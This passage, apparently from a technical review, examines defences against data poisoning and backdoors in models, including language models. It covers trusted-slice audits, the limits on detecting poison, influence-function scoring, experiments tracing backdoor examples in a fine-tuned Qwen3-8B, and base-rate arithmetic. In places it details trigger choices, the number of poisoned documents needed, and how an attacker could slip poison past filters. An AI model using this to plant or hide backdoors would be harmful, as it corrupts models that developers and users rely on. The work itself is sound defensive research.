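They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of training examples. The model shouldn't give the attacker's answer when there are no poisoned examples, so *g<sub>φ</sub>*(0) is low, but the attack works with all *p* of them, so *g<sub>φ</sub>*(*p*) is high. Somewhere between 0 and *p*, adding an example must therefore raise the output substantially. A stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the planted one, and they see no reason why a defence should remove the weaker of the two instead.

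To measure a feature's strength without knowing the trigger, the study trained 100,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used the results to estimate how much each training image affects the output on every other image. Training on an image with a strong feature helps models classify other images that share it, so the program searches for the group of images that help one another most. The study proves that this group is exactly the poisoned set if its assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough. Finding the group exactly would take too long, so in practice the program runs many approximate searches and removes the images that turn up most often.

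Across eight attack settings, the defence raised accuracy on images with the trigger from a range of 10.67% to 75.58% to a range of 83.13% to 85.06%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

In one of the eight settings, the assumption initially failed. The attack poisoned 5% of the images, and the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 60.9%. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding more poisoned images no longer changed the output of models trained on half the data, presumably because the models had already learned the trigger. The argument guarantees a large rise at some value of *k*, but the method measures strength only near one value, and in this setting the rise was not there. Training on 30% of the data raised the AUC to 99.34%. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned.

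Training a large language model 100,000 times is infeasible, but looking for what an attack needs in order to work can take much less computation. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, reason that a small set of poisoned image-text pairs must push training hard in one direction to have any effect. They look for traces of that shared push, such as a phrase that recurs with otherwise dissimilar images, without training the developer's model. Across 19 attack settings, their filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the settings, the attack's measured effect after training on the remaining data was at most 1%. The filter missed some attacks designed to evade it, and it also removed data from corpora that contained no poison, which is unsurprising because ordinary captions repeat phrases too.

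### How far the impossibility goes

These results show that detection can work well when its assumption holds. The indistinguishability argument rules out only a method that works without any assumption, and later theory makes this limit more precise.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) considers a defender who knows exactly how clean data is distributed, which is more than any reference slice could reveal. The defender has to decide whether a training set contains poison, without knowing what kind. If there are infinitely many possible data items, every detector does no better than guessing against some combination of clean data and attack. If there are finitely many, detection becomes feasible once the training set is large enough, but for images the size of CIFAR-10's, an error rate of 10% would require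 a training set of at least 10<sup>3697</sup> images.

A small example from the same paper shows why. The detector measures how the data is spread along one direction and compares this with the spread expected of clean data. An attacker who knows the direction moves the poisoned points so that nothing changes along it. The detector found nothing unusual even though half of the 150 points were poisoned.

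The proof assumes the worst possible clean data as well as the worst attack, and real data is unlikely to be that bad. Pichler and colleagues also say that detection can succeed in specific situations. If the defender also knew the distribution of the poison, the task would be an ordinary statistical test between two known alternatives. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) contains a similar theorem about recognising unfamiliar data, which is essentially what a trusted-data audit does. If the range of possible distributions is wide enough, no method can reliably recognise unfamiliar data for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

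Restricting the attacker can make defence possible. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses a game in which the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender tries to recognise the trigger when it appears. The defender can win if the model belongs to a simple enough class of functions. But someone who plants text on the web can choose the trigger.

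### What a few verified points can add

The theory is more encouraging if an auditor has a few items that really are clean. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies a dataset of *n* points in which only a fraction *α* come from the distribution of interest, *p*\*. The rest can be anything, including points chosen by an adversary. The task is to learn something about *p*\*, such as its mean.

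When *α*, the fraction of real points, is a half or less, the data alone may not be enough to identify which points are real. Suppose half of the points are real, and the fake half has the same shape but lies some distance away. The learner can narrow the answer down to two possibilities, but it cannot use the data to choose between them, because swapping the labels "real" and "fake" would leave the dataset unchanged.

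In *list-decodable learning*, a problem is (*m*, *ε*) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can output at most *m* answers, at least one of which is within error *ε* of the truth. In the *semi-verified model*, the learner also receives *k* verified points that are guaranteed to come from *p*\*, and can use them to choose an answer from the list.

About log *m* verified points should be enough to choose among *m* candidates. Suppose each verified point has an even chance of ruling out each wrong candidate. After *k* points, about *m*/2<sup>*k*</sup> wrong candidates remain on average. With 1,000 candidates, 10 points leave an average of about one wrong candidate, and 20 points leave about 0.001. Doubling the number of candidates requires only one more verified point.

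Conversely, a method that solves a problem with *k* verified points can be used to produce a list of candidate solutions without any. The learner picks *k* points at random from the untrusted data and treats them as verified. They are all real with probability *α*<sup>*k*</sup>, so after about (1/*α*)<sup>*k*</sup> attempts, at least one set is likely to be entirely real. Solving the problem once for each set gives a list of about (1/*α*)<sup>*k*</sup> candidates, which is 1,000 when *α* = 0.1 and *k* = 3.

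*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows that verifying a single value can be enough to determine all the others. Suppose a dataset contains true-or-false statements and reveals only that the two statements in every pair have the same value. Then the statements are either all true or all false, and checking one shows which.

In the main example, each reviewer judges 10 randomly chosen items, and the good reviewers make no mistakes. If more than one reviewer in 1,024 is good, the learner can recover almost all the correct answers after checking a fixed number of items, however many items there are. The threshold is 1/2<sup>10</sup> because 10 yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations. If exactly one reviewer in 1,024 is good, the others can arrange their answers so that every combination is equally common, and the dataset then contains no information about the correct answers.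 The result requires on the order of *n*<sup>10</sup> reviewers for *n* items, or about 10<sup>20</sup> reviewers for 100 items.

### Estimating a mean

For the mean, Charikar and colleagues prove that about 1/*α* candidates are enough. If the spread of the real data in any direction is at most *σ*, and there are at least *d*/*α* points in *d* dimensions, then one of the candidates is very likely to lie within a constant multiple of

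*σ* × √(log(2/*α*) / *α*)

of the true mean. If at least 51% of the data is real, a single answer is enough.

This works because bad data that resembles the real data can shift the answer only a little, while the algorithm can separate out, as its own cluster, any that lies far enough away to shift the answer a lot. The error bound doesn't grow with the number of dimensions *d*, whereas a typical real point lies about *σ*√*d* from the mean.

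The error grows as *α* shrinks, however, and choosing the best candidate from the list can't make it any smaller. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed in November 2025 that a longer list can make the error as small as the learner likes. For data that follows a normal distribution with the same known spread in every direction, a list of

*L* = exp(*O*(log<sup>2</sup>(1/*α*) / *ε*<sup>2</sup>))

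candidates contains one within *ε* of the true mean. They also prove that no method can manage with a substantially shorter list. About log *L* / *ε*<sup>2</sup> trusted points are then enough to find a good candidate.

The algorithm requires a very large amount of computation. Ignoring unknown constants, *α* = 0.25 and *ε* = 0.1 give a list of about 10<sup>83</sup> candidates, and the running-time bound grows even faster than the list. The proof also covers only this one kind of distribution, which web text certainly doesn't follow. Chen and colleagues mention that earlier work left open how to combine trusted and untrusted data with the best possible accuracy.

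These theorems are most useful when much of the data is bad, but an auditor of a web corpus is more likely to face a very small amount of poison. A simple calculation, not taken from these papers, shows the difference. At 1% contamination, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 items is entirely clean is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 0.004%, so the auditor would need to draw about 23,000 such samples before one was likely to be clean. If one item in a million is poisoned, the first sample has a 99.9% chance of being clean.

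In the heavily contaminated case, the auditor would have 23,000 candidate slices and could try to choose among them with a few verified items. But the verified items help only if a slice with some poison gives noticeably different results on them, and it probably wouldn't if the poison were a backdoor.

### Why good averages do not rule out a backdoor

Charikar and colleagues count a learner as successful when its average error over *p*\* is close to the lowest possible. A trigger that never appears in ordinary data does not affect that average, so a model can meet the guarantee and still have a backdoor.

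The effect on averages over the corpus is almost as small. In the earlier example, 250 documents among 260 million were poisoned. Even if the model's loss on each poisoned document changed by 10, a very large change, the average loss over the corpus would change by about 0.00001.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, work out when a classifier can be accurate on ordinary data and still have a backdoor. They define its memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that it could label in any way while remaining correct on ordinary data. No backdoor of the kind they define is possible if this capacity is zero for the triggers available to the attacker, but some backdoor will work if it is at least one.

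For a linear classifier, the capacity comes from directions in which the ordinary data doesn't vary. If the data varies in only *s* of *d* dimensions, the capacity is at least *d* − *s*, and an attacker can hide the trigger in one of the unused directions. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the classifier's complexity and the attacker's target success rate, not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share can be very small. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, although the proof covers much simpler models.

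Accuracy on clean data can improve as the trigger gets stronger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) derives this result for simple classifiers and reports the same pattern in experiments with a larger image model.

Manoj and Blum show that a defender can do better by looking at the worst case instead of the average. Suppose the defender knows every alteration an attacker might use as a trigger. The defender can then try to train a model that classifies each training example correctly under all of them. With enough data, either training succeeds and the model resists the backdoor, or training fails, which shows that the data is corrupt. Under this assumption, filtering out the poison and learning a model that resists it are nearly equivalent problems.

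The assumption is reasonable if the possible triggers are small changes to a photograph. In text, nobody can list all the possible triggers, because a trigger could be a phrase, a topic or, as in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, the name Michael.

### Where the verified points come from

The semi-verified model also requires the verified points to come from *p*\*, the same distribution as the real data. Meister and Valiant describe a company that has a large survey of customers' preferences and wants to know what students prefer. The survey doesn't record who is a student, so the company asks a few students to rate a small number of random products. Here *p*\* is easy to define, and the company can find more students whenever it needs them.

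For a web crawl, *p*\* would have to be the crawl as it would have been without poison. To sample from that, the auditor would already have to know which items are poisoned. A random sample of the actual crawl may include poison, and vetted text from elsewhere comes from a different distribution, so even a perfect method would only pick out documents like the vetted ones. That would suit the company in the survey example, which wants to separate students from everyone else, but not an auditor.

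In a related setting, *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves that one possible way out of this circle, using the untrusted data to certify more of itself, is impossible. An operator wants to control a machine using old sensor records, some of which were in storage that an attacker could alter. The proof describes two situations that produce identical records. In one, nobody has tampered with anything. In the other, one sensor also picks up part of a second sensor's signal, and the attacker subtracts exactly that part from the first sensor's record. Any program that sees only the records must reach the same verdict in both.

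The operator therefore can't identify any of the unprotected records as clean with certainty, even if most of them are clean and the operator knows the maximum number of altered records. The proof assumes an attacker who knows everything about the machine, which Shinohara and colleagues accept is unrealistic, so it doesn't rule out a good guess about which records are clean.

Their own solution starts with the protected records alone and then takes new measurements from the running machine, which they assume the attacker can't alter. An auditor can protect a web corpus from the moment of collection, but has no comparable way to measure it again, because a new crawl would also be mostly text from strangers.

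## Comparing the rest of the corpus with the slice

An auditor who accepts a slice *R* despite these doubts must then choose how to compute the score *s*(*x*, *R*) for each item *x* in the rest of the corpus. The methods that need the least compute compare the item's text with the text in *R*. More compute-intensive methods measure or estimate how training on the item changes a model's performance on *R*.

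### Words and embeddings

A word-frequency score needs only two sets of counts. For each word *w*, the auditor finds the share of documents that contain it in the corpus, *f<sub>D</sub>*(*w*), and in the slice, *f<sub>R</sub>*(*w*), and computes

*P*(*w*) = *f<sub>D</sub>*(*w*) / (*f<sub>D</sub>*(*w*) + *f<sub>R</sub>*(*w*))

This ratio is 0.5 for a word that is equally common in the slice and the rest of the corpus, and 1 for a word that never appears in the slice. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) explains that the spam filter SpamBayes uses the same ratio to compare spam with legitimate email. SpamBayes moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, because a few occurrences are weak evidence, and then combines up to 150 of the most extreme scores in each message. An auditor could score documents in the same way.

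Counting words takes one pass through the corpus, little compute and no model. But most words are rare. In the earlier example of 260 million documents and a slice of 10,000, a word has to appear in about 26,000 documents to show up once in the average slice. A trigger string found only in 250 poisoned documents would score close to 1, but so would a huge number of surnames, product names and misspellings. An ordinary word used as a trigger, like the name Michael in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, wouldn't stand out.

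The second method is the one outlined at the start, the distance from a document's embedding *e*(*x*) to the nearest trusted one:

*s*(*x*, *R*) = min<sub>*r* in *R*</sub> ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*r*)‖

Using the distance to the fifth-nearest document instead would make the score less sensitive to a few bad items. The distance to the average of *R* is even less sensitive to them, but an average of recipes, court records and source code doesn't resemble any of the three.

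An embedding model has to process every document once. Training a model on a text takes roughly three times as much computation as running it on the same text, so a 100-million-parameter embedding model would need about 0.5% of the computation used to train a seven-billion-parameter model on the same documents. The comparison usually fails by raising many false alarms on subjects that the slice doesn't cover.

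Resemblance to trusted text may not even be a good sign of quality. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on web text with models of 125 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Choosing training documents by their similarity to a reference corpus, or by general-purpose embeddings, did no better than choosing them at random. The experiments measured how useful the documents were for training, not whether anyone had poisoned them.

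### The difference between two models' losses

An auditor can also train one model on the slice and another on the corpus, and compare how well they predict each document:

*s*(*x*, *R*) = *L*(*x*; *θ<sub>R</sub>*) − *L*(*x*; *θ<sub>D</sub>*)

*L* is the loss, and *θ<sub>R</sub>* and *θ<sub>D</sub>* are the parameters of the two models. A high score means that something in the corpus but not in the slice, possibly a backdoor, makes *x* easy to predict. Koh and colleagues defeated a loss detector that used only the second model and discarded items with high loss. They showed that poisoned items can have low loss under a model trained on them. When the score is the difference between the two losses, a low loss under *θ<sub>D</sub>* raises it. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) report in *Follow the Gradient* that SEAL uses a related loss gap to select safer fine-tuning data.

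For a web corpus, the slice is far too small to train a good language model. Ten thousand documents of 1,000 tokens each contain ten million tokens, while the Olmo 3 training mix has about six trillion. The slice model would predict nearly everything badly, and it would trail the other model most on subjects missing from the slice. Starting both models from the same pretrained model would help, but that model was probably trained on web data too.

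Averaging the loss over a whole document also hides short passages. If 20 of a document's 1,000 tokens are suspicious and the two models' losses on them differ by 5, the average difference rises by only 20 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.1. The auditor also has to train a model on the suspect corpus before checking it. Training a small model would take less compute, but it might not learn the same backdoor.

### Retraining with and without an item

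Reject on Negative Impact, the 2008 defence that trains a model with and without each new item, measures harm directly. The auditor splits the slice into a training part *T* and a test part *V*, and the score is the extra error on *V* after adding the item to *T*:

*s*(*x*, *R*) = *L*(*V*; *T* + *x*) − *L*(*V*; *T*)

In the original test, Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training emails and 50 test emails from the spam filter's initial pool of messages, and averaged the result over five random draws. The poisoned emails contained whole dictionaries of ordinary words, so a filter trained on them as spam would block legitimate messages. Each poisoned email reduced the number of correctly recognised legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple threshold caught all the poisoned emails without a false alarm.

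The method failed when the poisoned emails were meant to block one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Those emails had little effect on how the test messages were classified, so their scores looked like those of ordinary spam.

Testing each of the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo 3 pool this way would take about 1,500 years on one machine, even if every training run took only a second. One email full of dictionary words can easily change a filter trained on 20 messages, but Souly and colleagues found that even 100 poisoned documents failed to create their backdoor in larger models. Adding one such document to a clean slice would probably have no measurable effect, whatever the test set contained. Matlin and colleagues also point out that the scores of individual documents don't add up to the effect of the group.

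### Correcting labels to fit trusted items

Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, avoid testing items one at a time. Their method, DUTI, looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make a model trained on the corrected data agree with the trusted items. If *X* is the training data, *Y* its original labels and *Y*′ the proposed ones, DUTI minimises

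*c* × *L*(*R*; *θ*) + *L*(*X*, *Y*′; *θ*) + *γ* × *d*(*Y*′, *Y*)

where *θ* comes from training on *X* with the labels *Y*′. The first term penalises errors on the trusted items, and *c* sets how much they count. The second requires the new labels to be consistent with one another, and *d* measures how far they have moved from the originals. A large *γ* makes changes expensive. The program starts with a *γ* that permits only the most useful changes and keeps halving it until it has flagged as many items as an expert has time to check.

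In one experiment, 133 of 400 images of handwritten digits had wrong labels, and DUTI had 160 trusted images to work from. It corrected more than half of the wrong labels within its first 200 suggestions. In another experiment, 24 of 100 points on a curve were wrong, and the three trusted points were all near one side of the faulty region. Nearest-neighbour distance and influence functions, described below, found only the errors close to the trusted points and missed about half. DUTI found errors throughout the region, because correcting some labels made the others inconsistent.

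The trusted items have to be informative as well as correct. One toy dataset records which graduates of a school for wizards were hired, and the hiring decisions are biased against well-educated applicants from non-magical families. Trusted decisions about applicants from old magical families could all be correct and still be no help in detecting the bias. DUTI also flagged correct labels when the trusted items came from a region that the training data barely covered.

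The program retrains the model at every step, which limits it to a few thousand training items. It could suit a small collection of labelled examples, but most web documents have no separate label to correct.

### Estimating influence without retraining

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) defines the true influence of a training item as the change in loss between a model trained without it and one trained with it. Influence functions estimate that change from a single trained model. For an audit, the score is

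*s*(*x*, *R*) = −∇*L*(*R*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*x*)

- *L*(*x*) is the trained model's loss on the item, and *L*(*R*) is its average loss on the slice.
- ∇ denotes the gradient, a list with one number for each model parameter that gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases.
- *H*, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how strongly the training data as a whole resists a change in each parameter or combination of parameters.
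- *H*<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of that table. Multiplying by it converts the push from *x* into an estimate of how far the parameters would move.
- T turns the first list on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number.

A positive score *s* means that giving *x* a little more weight in training would raise the loss on the slice, so the auditor flags the items with the highest scores. With *n* training items, removing *x* should change the slice loss by about −*s*/*n*.

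Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, checked such predictions by removing training items and retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. The theory assumes that the training loss has one lowest point and that the model has reached it. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that researchers usually just apply the formula to the parameters at the end of training.

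A model with seven billion parameters would have a Hessian with about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries. Koh and Liang therefore estimate the product *H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*R*) with an iterative calculation that doesn't require writing out *H*. Estimating it for many test items is slow, but an audit with one slice needs only one estimate, because ∇*L*(*R*) is the same for every document. Most of the computation is then finding ∇*L*(*x*) for every document in the corpus, which takes about as much work as training on the corpus once.

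Reddy and colleagues reduce the computation by leaving out *H*, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and computing gradients only for its last four layers. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in 61 minutes on eight H100 processors. At that speed, the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo 3 pool would take about 84,000 processor-hours, or three and a half days on 1,000 processors. Long web pages would take longer, but a large developer could afford it.

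### Why a slice without the trigger can miss a backdoor

The compute needed for the score matters less if the score can't detect the poison. Retraining and influence both measure harm to the model's performance on *R*, and a successful backdoor does almost no harm there unless *R* contains the trigger.

Suppose a model rates reviews as favourable (1) or unfavourable (−1). It predicts *a* for a review without the trigger and *a* + *b* for one with it. The loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the label. All 20 training reviews are really favourable. Sixteen lack the trigger, and one of these is accidentally labelled −1. Four contain the trigger, of which three are poisoned and labelled −1, and one is unpoisoned and correctly labelled.

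After training, *a* equals the average label of the first 16 reviews, 0.875, and *a* + *b* equals the average label of the other four, −0.5. On a slice of correctly labelled reviews without the trigger, the loss is ½ × 0.125<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.008. Retraining without the mislabelled review raises *a* to 1 and cuts this loss to zero. Retraining without one or all three of the poisoned reviews changes neither *a* nor the slice loss.

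The influence calculation agrees. The gradient of the slice loss is (−0.125, 0). Its second number is zero because *b* has no effect on reviews without the trigger. The Hessian has rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2), and its inverse has rows (1.25, −1.25) and (−1.25, 6.25). A poisoned review has the gradient (0.5, 0.5), which becomes (0, 2.5) after multiplication by the inverse. In other words, giving the review more weight would move *b* but not *a*. Its score is

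−[(−0.125 × 0) + (0 × 2.5)] = 0

The table also gives the scores when the reference is a single review that contains the trigger and has the correct label.

| Training review | Score, reference without the trigger | Score, reference with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled by accident, no trigger | 0.29 | 0 |
| Poisoned | 0 | 3.75 |
| Correct, no trigger | −0.02 | 0 |
| Correct, with the trigger | 0 | −11.25 |

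With the first reference, the audit finds the accidental labeling error but misses all the poisoned examples. One suitable example in the second reference is enough to reverse this. A larger clean slice wouldn't help, because reviews without the trigger contribute zero to the second part of the gradient. DUTI would have the same problem, since trusted items without the trigger provide no basis for changing the poisoned labels.

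A real network uses many of the same parameters to process triggered and ordinary text, so the scores of poisoned items would usually be small rather than exactly zero. The auditor would then have to find these items among billions of clean documents that also have small scores.

### Experiments that changed the reference

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested clean and triggered references directly. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every bad item ranks above every good one and roughly equals the share of bad items when the ranking is random.

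A clean reference worked well for wrong labels. The training set was 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of them mislabelled, and the reference was 5,000 verified images. A gradient score called TracIn reached 0.602, compared with 0.216 for similarity to the verified images and 0.198 for a random ranking. Removing the 10% of images that TracIn ranked as most harmful raised the retrained model's accuracy by 3.2 points. Wrong labels damage ordinary predictions, so they affect the loss on ordinary images.

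The backdoor test used Qwen3-8B, an open language model, fine-tuned on 5,000 science questions. A tenth of the examples taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a particular context. Another tenth contained the trigger in a different context and had correct answers, so the trigger alone didn't identify the backdoor examples. The team varied the reference question and the answer they were trying to trace to training examples. The gradient scores below estimate how much each training example raises the model's raw score for that answer.

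| Method | Trigger, wrong answer | Trigger, correct answer | No trigger, wrong answer | No trigger, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.872 | 0.061 | 0.308 | 0.165 |
| GradSim | 0.221 | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.115 |
| TRAK | 0.193 | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.114 |
| LESS | 0.183 | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.111 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Random ranking | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

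With ordinary questions and correct answers as the reference, none of the methods did much better than random. Even with the exact bad behaviour as the reference, only TracIn worked really well. Removing its 500 top-ranked examples and retraining cut attack success from 80.9% to 5.3%, almost as low as the 5.0% from removing all the poison. Removing the top 500 from GradSim, TRAK or LESS left attack success at about 80%, as random removal did.

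But the last column may understate how well clean references work. The ranking puts examples that support the chosen answer first, while a trusted-data audit is meant to find examples that work against correct answers. When the team instead measured the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival, TracIn scored 0.061 with ordinary questions, close to the minimum of about 0.05. The poisoned examples must therefore have been near the bottom of the ranking, and reading it from the bottom might have found them.

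This is probably because TracIn adds up gradients from several stages of training. Early on, the model hasn't learned to treat triggered questions differently, so a poisoned example acts like an ordinary wrong answer. In the review example, this stage comes before *b* has taken over the effect of the poison. An audit that includes early stages of training may therefore detect some backdoors that are invisible in the finished model. The experiment doesn't show whether this would work for fluent text without an obvious wrong answer, or when far fewer than a tenth of the examples are poisoned.

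### Clean data and known bad behaviour as references

An auditor can compare the corpus with a reference of clean data, which represents what the model should keep doing. This doesn't require knowing what the poisoner wants, but it may miss poison that leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged. The auditor can instead use known bad behaviour as the reference and look for training items that push the model towards it. This can reveal the source of a backdoor, but only after someone has found an example of the behaviour or guessed what it might be.

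With such an example, detection can be nearly perfect. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares the model's internal representations and their gradients instead of gradients for all its parameters. For each training example, the method joins the representation at the end of the prompt to a gradient showing how the representation at the start of the response would have to change to make that response more likely. It then measures how similar the result is to the one calculated in the same way for a bad response.

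The team fine-tuned three language models on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned with a fixed trigger. Given a triggered prompt and the bad response, their method had an area under the precision-recall curve of about 1.0 for all three models. Six existing methods and one variant scored between 0.04 and 0.11, compared with about 0.05 for random guessing. However, an auditor who already knew the trigger could have found the same examples with a text search. The method is more useful when someone has a bad response but doesn't know which part of the prompt caused it.

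A broader reference can help even without a trigger. Reddy and colleagues collected 43,469 unsafe responses and removed the 20% of examples in the Tulu 3 fine-tuning dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses. A model trained on the rest gave in to 37% of automated attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 47.7% after training on the full dataset. Two other models improved by seven or eight points. When a language model instead chose the same number of examples to remove by judging their content, the rate was 47.3%. Nobody had planted the harmful influence in this data, however, and discarding nearly 190,000 examples is an imprecise way to find a few hundred.

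The same team also studied two models that behaved badly in ordinary conversations after training on code with security flaws. They used the models' own harmful answers as the reference and tried to separate 6,000 flawed code examples from 6,000 matched secure ones. The AUC was 0.865 for one model and 0.604 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. Because the reference came from models that had already learned the behaviour, the method was a way to trace its cause rather than screen the data before training.

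Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on a few thousand to a million examples. Matlin and colleagues describe a pretraining experiment by Coalson and others, who trained a small model on a billion tokens of web text and used toxic text as the reference. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Scoring individual tokens worked much better, because many of the documents were mostly harmless.

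An auditor who has not yet seen any bad behaviour can still test for likely kinds, such as unsafe advice or insecure code. TracIn scored 0.308 in the third column of the table, about three times the random level, which suggests that knowing the unwanted answer without the trigger can help somewhat. But a poisoner can choose a behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. For example, Souly and colleagues trained a backdoor that made the model switch to German, which would not have resembled any of the 43,469 unsafe responses.

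## What a passed audit shows

How far a developer can trust the documents that pass an audit depends on the audit's false-alarm rate, its miss rate, and how much poison the corpus contained. The false-alarm rate is the easiest of these to estimate. If poison is rare, nearly every flagged document is clean, so the false-alarm rate is close to the share of the corpus that the audit flags.

### Base rates

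Take again the corpus of 260 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. An audit with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags

0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 poisoned documents

0.01 × 259,999,750 ≈ 2.6 million clean documents

Only about one flagged document in 10,500 is poisoned. A flagged document is 99 times as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random, but the chance for a random document is only about one in a million.

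Most people overestimate what a positive result from such an accurate test means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious computer commands, illustrates it with an example from Axelsson. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it has a 1% false-alarm rate, about 99% of the people who test positive are healthy, even if the test never misses a case. The study's own detector produced far more false alarms than its designers had expected, for the same reason. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) warns of a similar problem in detecting poison in the document collections that language models search for answers. When attacks are rare, false alarms outnumber real detections unless the false-alarm rate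 is extremely low. In the corpus of 260 million documents, that rate would have to be about one in a million for even half of the flags to be correct.

Further tests could narrow the flagged set. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 26,000 clean documents and 245 poisoned ones would fail both. A third such test would leave about 260 clean and 243 poisoned. But the tests' errors are unlikely to be independent, because an unusual but harmless document tends to look unusual to every test that uses the same slice.

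The study of malicious commands recommends accepting more false alarms and having analysts sort through them, because tightening the detector could make it miss real attacks. At three minutes per document, one person would need about 72 years to sort through 2.6 million. But a corpus auditor, unlike a doctor, can discard everything flagged without finding out which items were bad. That would leave two or three of the 250 poisoned documents on average, far too few for the backdoor in this example. So a low base rate makes the poison hard to identify, but not necessarily hard to remove. The developer would lose 1% of the clean data, which matters little if the losses are spread evenly.

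The number of flags is also almost useless for deciding whether the corpus contained any poison. Even if the auditor knew that the false-alarm rate was exactly 1%, chance would typically move the number of flagged documents by about 1,600 in either direction, while the 250 poisoned documents would add only about 245.

### What a filter costs the attacker

An attacker who expects a good filter can plant more poison. Banerjee and Aarne start from 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens. To get that much past a filter that catches 99% of the poison, the attacker needs to plant about 29 million tokens. If the filter catches 99.9%, the attacker needs 287 million, which is still only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens used to train their hypothetical five-trillion-parameter model. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters can let through enough poison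 to change a model's behaviour.

Banerjee and Aarne assume that the filter has no false alarms, though they point out that real filters would also remove a lot of harmless data. They also assume that every poisoned document has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through. An attacker who could find out which documents get through could plant only those and would need no more than the original 250. This is one reason Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filters secret, even by having separate teams work on different stages.

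The calculation also assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained. Its document length is a little low, since the poisoned documents in those experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. Using that average raises the total to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the corpus, which doesn't change the conclusion.

The filter is stronger than the tiny percentage makes it look, because the attacker now has to plant 250,000 documents instead of 250, which would rule out anyone working by hand.

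That much poison would also be easier to find. In the corpus of 260 million documents, with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 9% of the flagged documents would be poisoned. Someone who read 50 of them at random would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, assuming they could recognise it. In a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, with 1,000 tokens per document, they would have to read about 12,000 flagged documents for a 95% chance. That would take about 600 hours, which a large developer could manage. An attacker facing a good filter would therefore gain more by evading it than by adding enough poison to overwhelm it.

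### What a filter removes when there is no poison

False alarms are rarely spread evenly. In tests published in September 2026, Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard, their filter for captioned images, on data with no planted poison. They tested it on three image collections separately, then on a mix with equal numbers of examples from those three and a fourth, CIRR.

| Source | Removed when filtered alone | Removed within the mixture |
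|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 5.00% | 41.42% |
| COCO, training images | 10.00% | 7.07% |
| COCO, validation images | 5.01% | 5.73% |
| CIRR | Not tested | 25.77% |
| Whole mixture | | 20.00% |

The filter removed Conceptual Captions pairs about eight times as often when they were mixed with other collections. TraceGuard looks for repeated phrases and for items whose images and captions have different sets of neighbours. Ordinary differences between collections can apparently produce both patterns. A web corpus combines far more than four sources, so such a filter could remove much of one harmless source while the overall removal rate still looked acceptable.

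A trusted-data audit can fail in the same way as TraceGuard when its reference slice covers a source poorly, even though TraceGuard doesn't use one. Auditors should therefore report false alarms separately for each source, language and document type.

A large removal isn't evidence of an attack either. TraceGuard always removes something, because it removes a preset minimum even when no group of items stands out. Li and colleagues caution against treating a removal as proof that a contributor acted maliciously.

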